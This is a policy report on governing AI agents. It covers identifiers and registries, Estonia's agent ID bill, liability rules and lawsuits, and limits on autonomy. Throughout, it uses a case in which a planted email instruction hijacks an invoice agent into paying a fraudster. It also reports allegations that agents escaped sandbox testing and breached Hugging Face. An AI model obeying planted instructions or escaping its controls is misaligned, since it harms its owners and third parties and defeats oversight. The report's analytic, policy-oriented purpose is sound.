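The Philadelphia police could not have learned from any company's internal approval prompts or logs that an AI agent had sent the false tip they received. Researchers proposed several tools to fill this gap, most of which work only if separate organisations cooperate. They include identifiers that any website or business can read, registries that link an agent to a responsible person, separate channels for agents' traffic, and ways to hold agents to agreements and reverse their actions. In November 2026 Estonia's cabinet approved a bill that would let individuals register agents first and companies later.

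### Identifiers that strangers can read

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) defines an identifier as an attribute that every agent in a given domain has, with a different value for each agent. A version number or a digital fingerprint of the model is only a "partial identifier", because all agents built on the same release share it. If the manufacturer's bank learned only which model had ordered the €40,000 payment, it could not tell the manufacturer's agent from thousands of others. A central body could assign unique numbers, but the paper favors identifiers made unique by cryptography, which need no such body.

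A unique string alone doesn't show who is responsible for an agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes "identity binding", which means checking who a person or company is and then linking that identity to the agent or its actions. The identity need not be public. Similarly, anyone can read a car's number plate, but in many countries only certain people can look up the owner.

*IDs for AI Systems*, by Chan and colleagues, also suggests showing different readers different amounts of information. The bank, which deals with the agent directly, might see the deployer's name and some test results, while only an authority could see which employee had used the agent.

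The bank would benefit most in the invoice case. Once it knew that an agent had ordered the transfer, it could apply its own rule, such as a one-day hold on any agent's first payment to a new account. That would add a second check even if the manufacturer had set no rules.

The simplest identifier only discloses that an AI is involved. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues suggested that regulators could require agents to tell people they are not human, and EU law has required something close to this since August 2026. This puts the idea at the "required" level, but the agent papers did not cause the rule, because it was already in the Commission's 2021 draft. The rule also covers disclosure to people, not to a bank's computers, and does not show which agent is involved.

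Fuller identifiers are at the "recommended" level, through the EU's Code of Practice. There were reasons not to go further at the time. According to the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), identity frameworks for agents were at an early stage, and it was too soon to judge whether they would work at scale.

### Registries

A registry lets people look up an agent by its identifier. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) summarises a proposal by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach for three tiers of registration modelled on company law. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration records its function, its deployer, the data it may use and its level of autonomy, and gives the deployer some legal protection in return. Full registration adds a procedure for disputes and a surety bond, which is money pledged in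 advance against possible claims.

The EU AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to register themselves and the system in an EU database before putting it on the market. Blycha and colleagues point out that this requirement probably misses most agents, because they fall outside the high-risk areas. The manufacturer's agent, for example, falls outside them. The database also records systems rather than running copies, so a hiring product would have one entry however many copies were running.

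A draft law that reached Vietnam's National Assembly in October 2026 would extend electronic identity to software and digital services, and make each one traceable to its owner or lawful manager. A bank could then find out whose agent it was dealing with, but not whether the agent had authority to make a payment. *AI Identity* found no US federal law on AI identity as of April 2026.

A registry is only as reliable as the checks on its entries. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One researcher found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without. A registry that let companies describe their own agents could have the same problem, because fraudsters might take the most care over their entries.

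### Estonia's agent code

Estonians already use state-backed digital identities to log in to services and sign documents. On 17 June 2026, Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed an advisory board's proposal to create "AI ID codes" for agents. According to the Government of Estonia's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026), an owner should be able to let an agent only view data, prepare a document, draw up a payment or act within a financial limit.

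In *Built for Delegation* (2026), Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, described Estonia's plan for AI agents as a modest extension of the country's existing system for delegating authority, with no new rights for agents. He wrote that coverage such as Bloomberg's, whose headline said Estonia would grant AI bots legal rights, missed the point. By his account, the plan has domestic origins. Its limits on an agent's powers resemble those in the delegation research by South and colleagues, but this similarity is the only evidence that the research influenced the plan.

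By October the plan had become smaller, as Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) describes.

| | Initial plan | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who could register an agent | Individuals and companies | Individuals only, at first |
| Agents per person | Several | One |
| Purpose of the code | To give the agent an official digital identity with limited powers | To distinguish a person from the agent acting for them |

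The code would go into a shared register, where authorities could check who an agent was acting for. The economy minister, Liina Vahtras, said it would not give agents their own identities, which is almost the opposite of the June announcement. An Estonian manufacturer could not register its invoice agent in the first stage.

The government allowed 12 days for consultation on the bill, which practitioners, state bodies and lawyers all criticised (Pruul, 2026, *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах*). Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of comments that called the draft incomplete, contradictory and potentially dangerous. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, said that an agent would also need to be able to prove its identity and sign documents as securely as a person can with a national ID card.

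This objection is serious because, if a fraudster's agent could present somebody else's code, investigators using the register would trace the fraud to an innocent person. Chan and colleagues had warned of this kind of attack in 2024.

Estonia's cabinet approved the bill on 12 November. According to *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026), it would amend the Public Information Act. Daily Baltic reports that no ministry had approved the draft by the deadline and that the State Chancellery was the only government body that had. Pruul reported on the day of the cabinet's approval that supporters called the plan a bold step and critics called it a publicity stunt.

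Estonia's plan is closest to the "promised" level, although a government made the promise, not a company. Passing the bill would not by itself move the idea up to "required", because the bill makes registering an agent optional.

### The call for "birth certificates"

In the United States, demand for a common system has come from inside the government. Doug Cossa, the intelligence community's chief information officer, told a defence conference on 10 August 2026 that the government may need digital birth certificates for agents, according to Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’* (2026).

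Cossa worried that agencies, after years of giving people and devices as little access as possible, were now giving agents everything they needed to work independently. He said the approach could succeed only with a common identity system, which the government still lacked. His office had invested in a shared identity service and planned to begin pilots in the autumn, PYMNTS reports.

A birth certificate would record an agent's origin, which is useful when agents can start other agents, but it could not show what happened to the agent afterward. The manufacturer's agent had a legitimate origin, yet a sentence in an email caused it to act against its owner.

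Cossa's remarks are weaker than formal advice, so they do not raise the idea to the "recommended" level. They also concern the government's own networks. An identity that every US agency recognised would be a real improvement on one that works inside a single organisation, but it would not help a bank or the Philadelphia police unless the government let outsiders read it.

### Separate channels and binding agreements

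A separate channel for agents could be a dedicated software interface or block of internet addresses. Payment companies already isolate the systems that handle card details, and home routers offer a guest network for unfamiliar devices.

The separation would matter most in an emergency. If a malicious message spread from agent to agent, a bank could close its agent channel while customers continued to log in themselves. The bank could also apply stricter rules to every payment through the channel, regardless of the controls each customer used. An interface built for agents has fewer places to hide a malicious instruction than a web page, although a fraudster could still plant one in ordinary text.

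Chan and colleagues warned in 2025 that the opportunity to attract agents to separate channels might not last. At the time, agents struggled with websites built for people, so a simpler interface was appealing. Agents such as OpenAI's dots can now browse and shop on the ordinary web. To get agents to use a separate channel, a bank might have to limit automated use of its main website or make the channel faster.

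Commitment devices penalize breaking an agreement or make it impossible. In escrow, for example, a third party holds the buyer's money until the seller delivers. A smart contract is software that releases a payment automatically once it detects that certain conditions are met. Agents could use either to deal with strangers they have no other reason to trust.

If the manufacturer's agent had put the €40,000 in escrow until the goods arrived, the money would still have gone to the fraudster's account, because the real supplier had delivered the goods. Escrow would have helped only if releasing the money also required the supplier to confirm the account through a known contact. Smart contracts are also limited by their need for a reliable digital source for facts such as whether a lorry has arrived.

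Agreements between agents can also cause harm. An agent that misunderstands its user may commit money to something the user doesn't want, and groups of agents may cooperate at the expense of everyone else.

Both tools belong to what the 2025 paper called shaping agents' interactions. The Singapore Consensus repeated that phrase as a research goal, not as advice to companies or governments.

### Reversing an agent's actions

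A rollback is straightforward when one organisation controls everything that has to be reversed. The manufacturer could restore its own accounts to the previous day's version without asking anybody. To recover the €40,000, its bank would have to request the money and the fraudster's bank would have to find that it was still there. A shared rollback system would need a way to reverse an action and a way for others to request a reversal.

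Chan and colleagues suggest that two users might agree beforehand to void a deal between their agents if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other. Sellers may dislike this because they need to predict how many orders will stand to know how much stock they need. Governments have overridden such reluctance before, as when US law gave consumers the right to dispute fraudulent credit card charges.

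Easy reversals can also make people careless. If the banks paid for every mistaken payment, the manufacturer would have less reason to supervise its agent, and the developer would have less reason to improve it. Insurance would partly address this, because the manufacturer would still pay a premium and a deductible.

In its January 2026 request, NIST only asked about rollbacks. Article 14 of the EU AI Act goes further for high-risk systems. Once the rules apply, the people overseeing these systems must be able to reverse their output. Providers must design their own systems to allow this, but the article does not oblige a bank in another country to return money.

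### What private schemes cover

Companies have built parts of this themselves. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, lets online shops recognise approved shopping agents by their digital signatures. According to *AI Identity*, the company Vouched offers "Know Your Agent" checks modelled on banks' checks on new customers, and HUMAN Security helps websites distinguish authorised agents from malicious bots.

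These schemes work for the shops and websites that join them. But *AI Identity* found that identity products for agents used incompatible credentials and relied on different authorities to vouch for them, so one service may not recognise an agent that another does. A card scheme would also not cover the manufacturer's bank transfer. Even if a shop knows an agent is legitimate, it may not know who will compensate it for a mistake.

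### Why the shared tools have moved slowly

Some of the delay occurred because no agency was responsible. NIST left agents from outside a company for later, and Cossa described a government that had no common system of its own. In Estonia, one minister took charge and a bill won cabinet approval within five months. Putting someone in charge can speed up a proposal, but it does not settle how to make it secure. Blycha and colleagues, who promote their own registry design, argue that other governments could move quickly by adding agents to their existing digital identity schemes, which already have regulators and technical standards. Estonia did roughly this, but still left companies out of the first stage.

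A bigger obstacle is that the benefits of agent IDs depend on others adopting them. Banks and websites have little reason to read IDs that few agents carry. *AI Identity* cites a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having identities of their own. Another 45.6% ran them on shared keys, so those agents would have no unique credential to present to an outside service.

Supporters of agent IDs can point to HTTPS, the system that secures connections to websites. Chan and colleagues note that it became normal without central enforcement, largely because browsers, search engines and other organisations promoted it. A few browser makers could warn almost everyone online about an insecure site. Banks might have similar influence over payments. If one large bank waived its one-day hold for agents with a valid ID, the manufacturer would have a reason to get an ID even if no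 supplier read it.

Blycha and colleagues add that delay makes the problem worse, because every unregistered agent that companies deploy lowers the share of agents that a register covers. They would therefore make registration a condition of deployment from the start. Cybernetica's criticism of the Estonian draft shows the risk of doing so, since an early mandate could commit a whole country to a weak design.

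Privacy is the strongest objection in principle. People may want an agent to contact a journalist or look for advice about an abusive employer without giving their names. Chan and colleagues accept that identity binding could deter whistleblowers and threaten people's safety. An attacker could also use a leaked log of IDs to learn which agents handle a lot of money and which websites they visit, and so where to plant instructions.

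They reply that an ID can reveal very little. It might prove only that a real person is responsible for the agent. A trusted intermediary would keep that person's name and release it for legal action, as internet providers do with customer details. Blycha and colleagues similarly propose a register that does not display names. This narrows the problem, but the intermediary becomes an attractive target, and the 2024 paper on IDs concedes that anyone who learns a user's identity may pass it on.

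There is less evidence that privacy has held governments back. The criticisms of the Estonian bill in *Daily Baltic* concern security and poor preparation. The privacy argument is also much stronger for individuals than for companies, whose names are usually in a public register already, yet Estonia chose to start with individuals.

When an agent is built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, there is no deployer between the agent and the internet to attach an ID. *AI Identity* points out that people can run many copies of a model at once, so nobody can guarantee that an identity belongs to a single copy without tying it to particular hardware. An unregistered agent could also pass itself off as ordinary software, which has no ID either.

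Proponents answer that other organisations can restrict unidentified agents, but they disagree about how severely. The 2024 paper proposes slowing such agents down while still letting them use a service. Blycha and colleagues propose that members of a register refuse them, which would leave unregistered agents with fewer places to operate as membership grew. Refusal would probably work better against criminals, but it would also shut out people with a good reason to stay anonymous.

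The last explanation, that many actions cannot be reversed, applies only to rollback. Nobody can undo an injury caused by a robot or make a stranger forget a leaked file. Chan and colleagues accept this and recommend prevention or compensation in such cases. But a bank can keep a payment reversible for a while by holding it. The bank would have to contact the finance manager during that time, since the real supplier might not complain for a month.

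## Liability for harm caused by agents

If the bank cannot recover the €40,000 from the fraudster, the manufacturer bears the loss at first, because paying a fraudster does not normally settle a debt to the real supplier, who can still demand the full price. Liability rules determine whether the manufacturer can recover some of the loss from the company that sold it the agent or from the developer of the underlying model. They also apply when an agent harms someone who never chose to use it. Researchers have proposed several new liability rules, but courts and regulators have so far relied mostly on existing ones.

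### Who would pay for the false invoice

Under a fault-based rule, a company pays if it failed to take reasonable care. For a deployer, reasonable care could mean limiting the agent's permissions and requiring approval for risky payments. The manufacturer let its agent pay a new account without approval, so a court might well find it careless. To recover part of the money, the manufacturer would have to show that the seller had been careless too, for instance by giving the agent no protection against planted instructions.

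A fault-based rule such as negligence leaves the loss with the victim when an agent causes harm even though everyone involved took reasonable care. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents will harm third parties.

Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill in July that would apply it to the developers of the most powerful systems. The institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence when only a few laboratories know the relevant design and safety choices. But the bill's strict liability rule covers only catastrophic harm, so it would not help the manufacturer.

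The legal scholar Anat Lior bases strict liability on an analogy with employment, according to the review *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026). An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, however carefully it chose and supervised them. Lior would hold those behind an AI agent liable in a similar way. She accepts that more than one party, such as a developer and a deployer, may share liability. She would also put a heavy burden on hackers after a security breach, which is fair but of little use if the hacker cannot be found.

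Employment is one part of agency law, the law on people who act for others. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) uses agency law to analyse what can go wrong with AI agents, but does not propose that courts apply it directly. Under the standard American summary of agency law, a computer program cannot be a legal agent. Kolt identifies three problems, all of which occurred in the invoice case. The manufacturer did not know what its agent had read. Its instruction to pay invoices that matched its orders left unclear whether the agent could accept a new account number. The agent also ended up serving the fraudster's interests.

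A human clerk who made the same mistake might lose his job, which gives him a reason to be careful. Comparing an AI agent to a clerk helps to identify whose instructions it was following, but the agent has no wages or savings, so it cannot pay damages. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) suggests using agency law, as a form of soft law, to improve the training of AI agents. This might make such mistakes rarer, but would not compensate the people harmed.

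Compulsory insurance would ensure there is money to pay claims. In October 2020 the European Parliament asked for a law that would make operators of high-risk AI strictly liable and require them to carry liability insurance. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposed compulsory insurance for developers in 2024. He also wanted courts to award punitive damages for modest harms that nearly became catastrophes.

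| Rule | Who would probably bear the €40,000 | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Fault-based duties | The manufacturer, perhaps with a contribution from the seller | Which precautions were reasonable |
| Strict liability for the developer | The developer, perhaps less a share for the manufacturer's carelessness | Whether the rule covers small and purely financial losses |
| Strict liability for the deployer | The manufacturer | Little, since it already bears the loss |
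| Agency-law analogy | The manufacturer | Whether it appeared to give the agent authority for the payment |
| Compulsory insurance | An insurer, less the manufacturer's deductible | Whether the policy covers the user's own losses to fraud |

Strict liability for the deployer matters more when the victim is an outsider. Suppose the hijacked agent had deleted the supplier's delivery records from a system the supplier shared with the manufacturer. A fault-based rule would require the supplier to investigate how the manufacturer had set up its agent. Under strict liability, the supplier would only have to show that the agent deleted the records and how much that cost.

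Blycha and colleagues argue that strict liability would discourage companies from using agents at all if there were no ways to trace and insure the risk. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several large insurers, including AIG, had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from ordinary business policies. A government that wanted to make insurance compulsory would first have to ensure that insurers offered it.

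### Europe's withdrawn directive

European institutions gradually weakened these ideas. The Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of September 2022 left out the strict liability and compulsory insurance that Parliament had wanted, and deferred both to a review five years after the rules were to take effect. The proposal kept liability based on fault but would have made fault easier to prove.

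It would have let a court order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. In some cases the court would also have presumed that a company's breach of duty had caused the system's harmful output, unless the company showed otherwise. For example, a job applicant who proved that an employer had ignored the instructions for supervising its hiring agent might not have had to prove that proper supervision would have changed the result. The manufacturer's agent is probably not high-risk, so the presumption would have applied to it only if a court found the causal link excessively hard to prove.

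In its February 2025 work programme, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", and it did so later that year. That reason is believable, because the proposal had made little progress in more than two years. Some people suspected American pressure, because the work programme came out on the day that US Vice President JD Vance criticised European technology regulation in Paris. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, also argued that a directive would not have produced uniform rules, because each country writes a directive into its own law.

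The revised Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, addresses some of the same issues. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. Someone harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from its maker without proving carelessness, and the maker of a defective component, such as an AI model, can also be liable. Blycha and colleagues note that courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after release. The directive also includes versions of the withdrawn proposal's two tools, letting courts order disclosure of evidence and presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm when a case is too technically complex to prove.

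However, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data. Property and data used for professional purposes are mostly excluded. A family whose personal agent erased its photographs could have a claim. The manufacturer could not claim, because it is a company and its loss was financial. The columnist whose agent bought $31 worth of eggs is an individual, but he could not claim either, because his loss was also financial.

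### California's one-sentence rule

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The Assembly approved the final text by 78 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316*.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) gives the reason: autonomous systems can behave in ways that neither developers nor deployers foresee, and courts may then struggle to apply rules that depend on foreseeability and blame. In a letter to the governor, published by the University of San Diego, the bill's supporters described it as a clarification of what even its opponents agreed the law should be. That helps explain the vote. If companies did not expect the defence to succeed, they lost little when legislators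 removed it.

Under California's AB 316, a company cannot defend itself by arguing that its agent acted independently. Most other defences remain available. AGORA's *California AB 316* lists evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others, meaning each party's share of the blame. Senators amended the bill in early September 2025 to clarify its effect on such defences, according to the California Legislature.

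If the manufacturer were in California and sued the company that sold it the agent, AB 316 would prevent the seller from defending itself by saying the agent had decided to pay on its own. The seller could still argue that the fraudster's crime was the real cause, that nobody could have foreseen this particular trick, or that the manufacturer should have required approval. The manufacturer would also have to prove its case under existing law, because AB 316 creates no new right to sue.

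The line between acting "autonomously" and acting "unforeseeably" remains unclear. A developer could argue that it tested the agent thoroughly and that no reasonable company would have predicted what the agent did. This is close to the forbidden argument that the agent acted autonomously, but a court would probably consider it because it concerns the developer's own conduct.

There is little sign that research on agents led to AB 316. The analysis written for legislators relies on negligence, product liability and an established summary of American tort law, and notes that courts had already adapted old principles to defective software. Kolt also called for developers to be liable, but many lawyers would have reached that conclusion independently.

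### Advice in India and drafts in Washington

The Data Security Council of India, an industry body set up by the country's software association, released a liability guide for AI agents on 30 October 2026. It explains how existing legal doctrines apply when several vendors contribute to one autonomous system, and where responsibility lies among them. According to Deccan Chronicle's *DSCI Releases India-Focused AI Liability Guide for Agentic AI* (2026), the guide proposes no new standards.

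The guide describes binding doctrines but is not itself binding. A judge could ignore its account of who should pay, and a company could do the same without breaking any rule. It also falls just short of the "recommended" level because an industry body wrote it, not the government. It may be most useful before anything goes wrong, for example when an Indian manufacturer negotiates with an agent's seller over who will cover a payment to an unverified account.

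In Washington, some people who oppose most other AI rules support liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that making AI creators liable was the best way to guarantee safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability law works better than new rules. Weil thinks existing law is not enough, because an agent could do something that would be criminal if a person did it, and the law might hold nobody responsible. The main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when nobody told the agent to break in.

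Members of Congress have drafted several answers to this, which differ mainly in whom they would hold liable and whether fault would matter.

| Proposal | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (2025) | Apply product liability to developers; deployers answer for unauthorised changes or misuse |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills |
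| CLAIM Act (Trahan's draft) | Make developers liable for harm even if they took reasonable care |

According to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), the AI LEAD Act would let a deployer ask the court to dismiss it from a case if the developer was available and solvent. The victim would then have a single defendant able to pay, and would not have to work out which company in the chain had made the mistake. But a deployer that gave its agent far too much access might escape liability it deserved.

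The CLAIM Act comes closest to the strict liability that researchers proposed. Representative Lori Trahan released a draft in October 2026 to make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A separate Senate draft from September would give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Depending on its final wording, such a law could replace AB 316 with a stronger rule or simply remove it.

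### Regulators use the powers they have

UK regulators applied existing law to AI agents. In January 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, said in a report on agentic AI that organisations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of the agents they develop or use. In March the Competition and Markets Authority told businesses that they are as responsible for an AI agent's dealings with customers as they are for an employee's, even if another company supplied the agent.

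These statements interpret duties that already bind companies, and the competition authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law. They cover only what the underlying law covers. The manufacturer is not a consumer, and the false invoice was not mainly a misuse of personal data, so neither regulator would be likely to help it recover the €40,000.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also used its long-standing authority over unfair or deceptive business practices. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The FTC is still gathering information and has not accused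 either company of breaking the law. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force the company to change how it designs its models.

California went further on 16 November, when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the July breach of Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, an old doctrine about conditions that endanger the community. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, missed signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about how closely it supervised the tests. It also states that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

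The complaint rejects the idea of a "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's decisions. AB 316 rests on the same reasoning, but in this case the state must also show that OpenAI's own conduct was unlawful. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson pointed to the technical and independent reports the company has published and the safeguards it has strengthened (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

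The case is at an early stage, and no ruling has been reported. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), published a week after the filing, added only Bonta's summary of the lawsuit from his newsletter. The claims are therefore still allegations, and human responsibility for this breach has not reached the "enforced" level.

Even if the state wins, the case would not settle who should compensate the victims of agents. Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices, pay penalties and give up the profits from its risky practices. Hugging Face is not a party to the case. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said there should be a way to hold companies accountable for such mistakes but that Hugging Face would not sue at that time, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?*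 (2026). Four campaign groups have brought a separate complaint against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX over a range of agent incidents. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also asks for court orders rather than damages.

### Can old doctrines reach everyone involved?

Courts have already handled some AI cases using ordinary legal principles. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable when its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about refunds, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The same year, a US court let a job applicant pursue a claim that Workday, which sells candidate-screening software, had acted as the employers' agent. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries, even though users could have checked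 them (Schneier 2026, *AI and Liability*).

An agent's unpredictability may be less of an obstacle to liability than it seems. Blycha and colleagues point out that foreseeability concerns the kind of harm, not the precise way it happens. A company that connects an agent to its bank account can foresee that someone will try to trick it into paying, even if it cannot foresee the exact wording that will succeed. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, expect plaintiffs to use developers' own warnings as proof that companies knew the risks, and company lawyers to respond by discouraging candour.

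The opposing argument is that these cases were simple. Air Canada ran its own chatbot on its own website and gave its own customer the wrong answer. With an agent, several companies may each have a plausible excuse. Governance Now's *Agentic AI* (2026) describes a seller who says the customer used the system outside its intended scope, a company that says it trusted a product it had paid for, and an engineer who says the model was never trained to deduct money. All of these could be true, and the customer would still have lost money. Contracts can make this worse. The Future of Life Institute says developers use them to shift liability to smaller companies that can neither test nor fix the underlying model.

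Courts already divide blame between drivers, car makers and repair shops, and in some cases let the victim claim the full amount from any one of them. Proof is the more serious problem. To show that the seller was careless, the manufacturer would need the agent's logs, details of how the seller had tested it, and probably an expert witness. This evidence may cost more than the €40,000 the manufacturer could recover. Old doctrines are therefore likely to work best for large cases that a state can afford to bring, and for small ones where the deployer is plainly responsible. Victims are most likely to bear the losses in between, where two or three companies are involved and there is a technical dispute about the cause.

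Liability is even harder to assign when an agent has no identifiable owner. In *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, Lopez (2026) accepts that the law can reach a company such as OpenAI but argues that this does not cover an agent that nobody owns. Lopez founded the AI Rights Institute and proposes a credit system for AI. Most agents do have an owner, so the immediate problem is finding that owner, and agent identifiers could help. If an agent really had no owner, strict liability and compulsory insurance would help only if the law also created a common fund, like those that some countries use to pay the victims of uninsured drivers.

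The proposals that advanced were those that least changed who pays for harm. AB 316 removed a defence that companies hardly expected to succeed. The European product rules extended an existing form of strict liability to software but kept its limits on who can claim. The stronger proposals would move large and uncertain costs onto developers, who have the money and a reason to oppose them. Draft bills in Congress now include strict liability for developers, probably partly because of the July breach. Compulsory insurance is less advanced than it was in 2020, when the European Parliament voted for it.

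## Mandatory safety reviews and limits on autonomy

Liability rules apply after an agent has harmed someone, but some researchers want stricter limits that apply earlier. They propose that developers never build fully autonomous agents, that an outside body certify how much autonomy an agent may have, or that outsiders review the most capable systems before release. On 29 September 2026, six technology leaders signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. The same day, a senator blocked a bill that would have required developers to give the government early access to new models.

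### The argument against full autonomy

In February 2025, four researchers at Hugging Face published *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh et al., 2025), which ranks systems by how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successively higher levels, the model chooses between set paths, decides which tools to use, and decides whether to continue. At the highest level, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs its own code, beyond any limits that people set in advance.

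They argue that each level takes some control away from people, and that the risks grow as control shrinks because the model's errors turn into actions that nobody is in a position to catch. Speed and convenience also increase, but they don't think these benefits justify the last level. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when US computers reported a huge Soviet missile attack and people averted disaster by checking other warning systems. They recommend that developers build only agents over which people keep some control.

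The problem with the ban Mitchell and colleagues propose is which agents it covers. The manufacturer's invoice agent paid €40,000 to a fraudster, but the ban would have allowed it because it wrote no code. Coding agents write and run code all day, usually to fix something harmless. Many of them might be exempt if a sandbox counts as a limit set in advance, but the ban would then be only as effective as the sandbox. Mitchell and colleagues could fairly reply that the July breach shows why nobody should rely on a sandbox.

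No government has adopted the ban that Mitchell and colleagues proposed. The closest bill in Congress, from Senator Bernie Sanders, would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). It would restrict AI based on how capable a system is, whereas Mitchell and colleagues object to how much a system does without people. Six days after the bill appeared, President Trump signed an order that renames AI "super intelligence", keeps the existing legal definition of AI for now, and gives his science adviser 60 days to draft a new one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*).

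### Certifying a level of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang proposed levels of autonomy for AI agents, which Singapore borrowed in 2026. They would let developers build highly autonomous agents but require evidence first. An outside body would issue a certificate stating the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its design and its surroundings. They treat autonomy as a design choice separate from ability, since a developer can make even a very capable agent ask permission before every step.

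"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" suggests testing how little human help an agent needs to reach a set standard. If an agent that pays a manufacturer's invoices were accurate enough only when a clerk approved each payment, it would be certified no higher than "collaborator", the second of five autonomy levels. The manufacturer's bank could then refuse payments from the agent if it ran above that level.

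A coding agent that writes its own programs but asks before running each one could be near the top of the scale in Mitchell's paper and near the bottom of the one in Feng's. A regulator would have to choose whether to measure what the software can do or what the user is supposed to do.

Certifying agents by the user's role has a serious weakness, because a certificate describes the agent's design and users may not do what the design expects of them. In Anthropic's test of approval prompts, most people approved a plainly dangerous command. A certificate could also be out of date within weeks, because the developer may replace the model or add a tool.

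Singapore's voluntary framework is the clearest example of graded autonomy in official texts on AI agents. The approach is much more developed in rules for road vehicles. California's rules for self-driving cars use levels defined by the engineering body SAE International, and a company needs a state permit before it puts driverless cars on public roads. In October 2023 the state suspended the permits of the operator Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The suspension was a limit on autonomy at the "enforced" level. But driving is one task, and regulators can count crashes. A general office agent might pay invoices and rank job applicants on the same day, and no single level of autonomy would suit both tasks.

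### Binding limits that already exist

Some US states already forbid AI to make certain decisions alone, though their laws don't use autonomy levels or single out agents. A 2025 Illinois law bars AI from making independent therapeutic decisions or conducting therapy with clients, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Since January 2025, California has allowed only qualified clinicians to deny an insured patient's treatment as medically unnecessary. Both laws reserve decisions for licensed professionals, so this approach would be hard to extend to the manufacturer, where paying a supplier requires no licence.

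Governments also limit their own use of AI. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, provide human oversight, and stop using systems that don't meet the requirements, although agencies can grant waivers. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons called for senior officials to review many such weapons before development and again before use. A June 2026 memorandum directs that AI systems used by national security agencies be steerable and controllable and preserve clear lines of accountability, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). These rules can apply to companies through government contracts, but they don't protect a private firm from harm caused by its own AI agent.

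### Outside review before release

The case for reviewing models before release predates most work on agents. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) concluded that checks had to come before release and include outside experts, and they discussed licensing as one way to enforce this. They based their case on three problems. Dangerous abilities can appear in a new model without warning, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and models can spread quickly through theft or open release, after which nobody can recall them. Several of the researchers worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and Anderljung later co-wrote *Infrastructure for AI Agents*.

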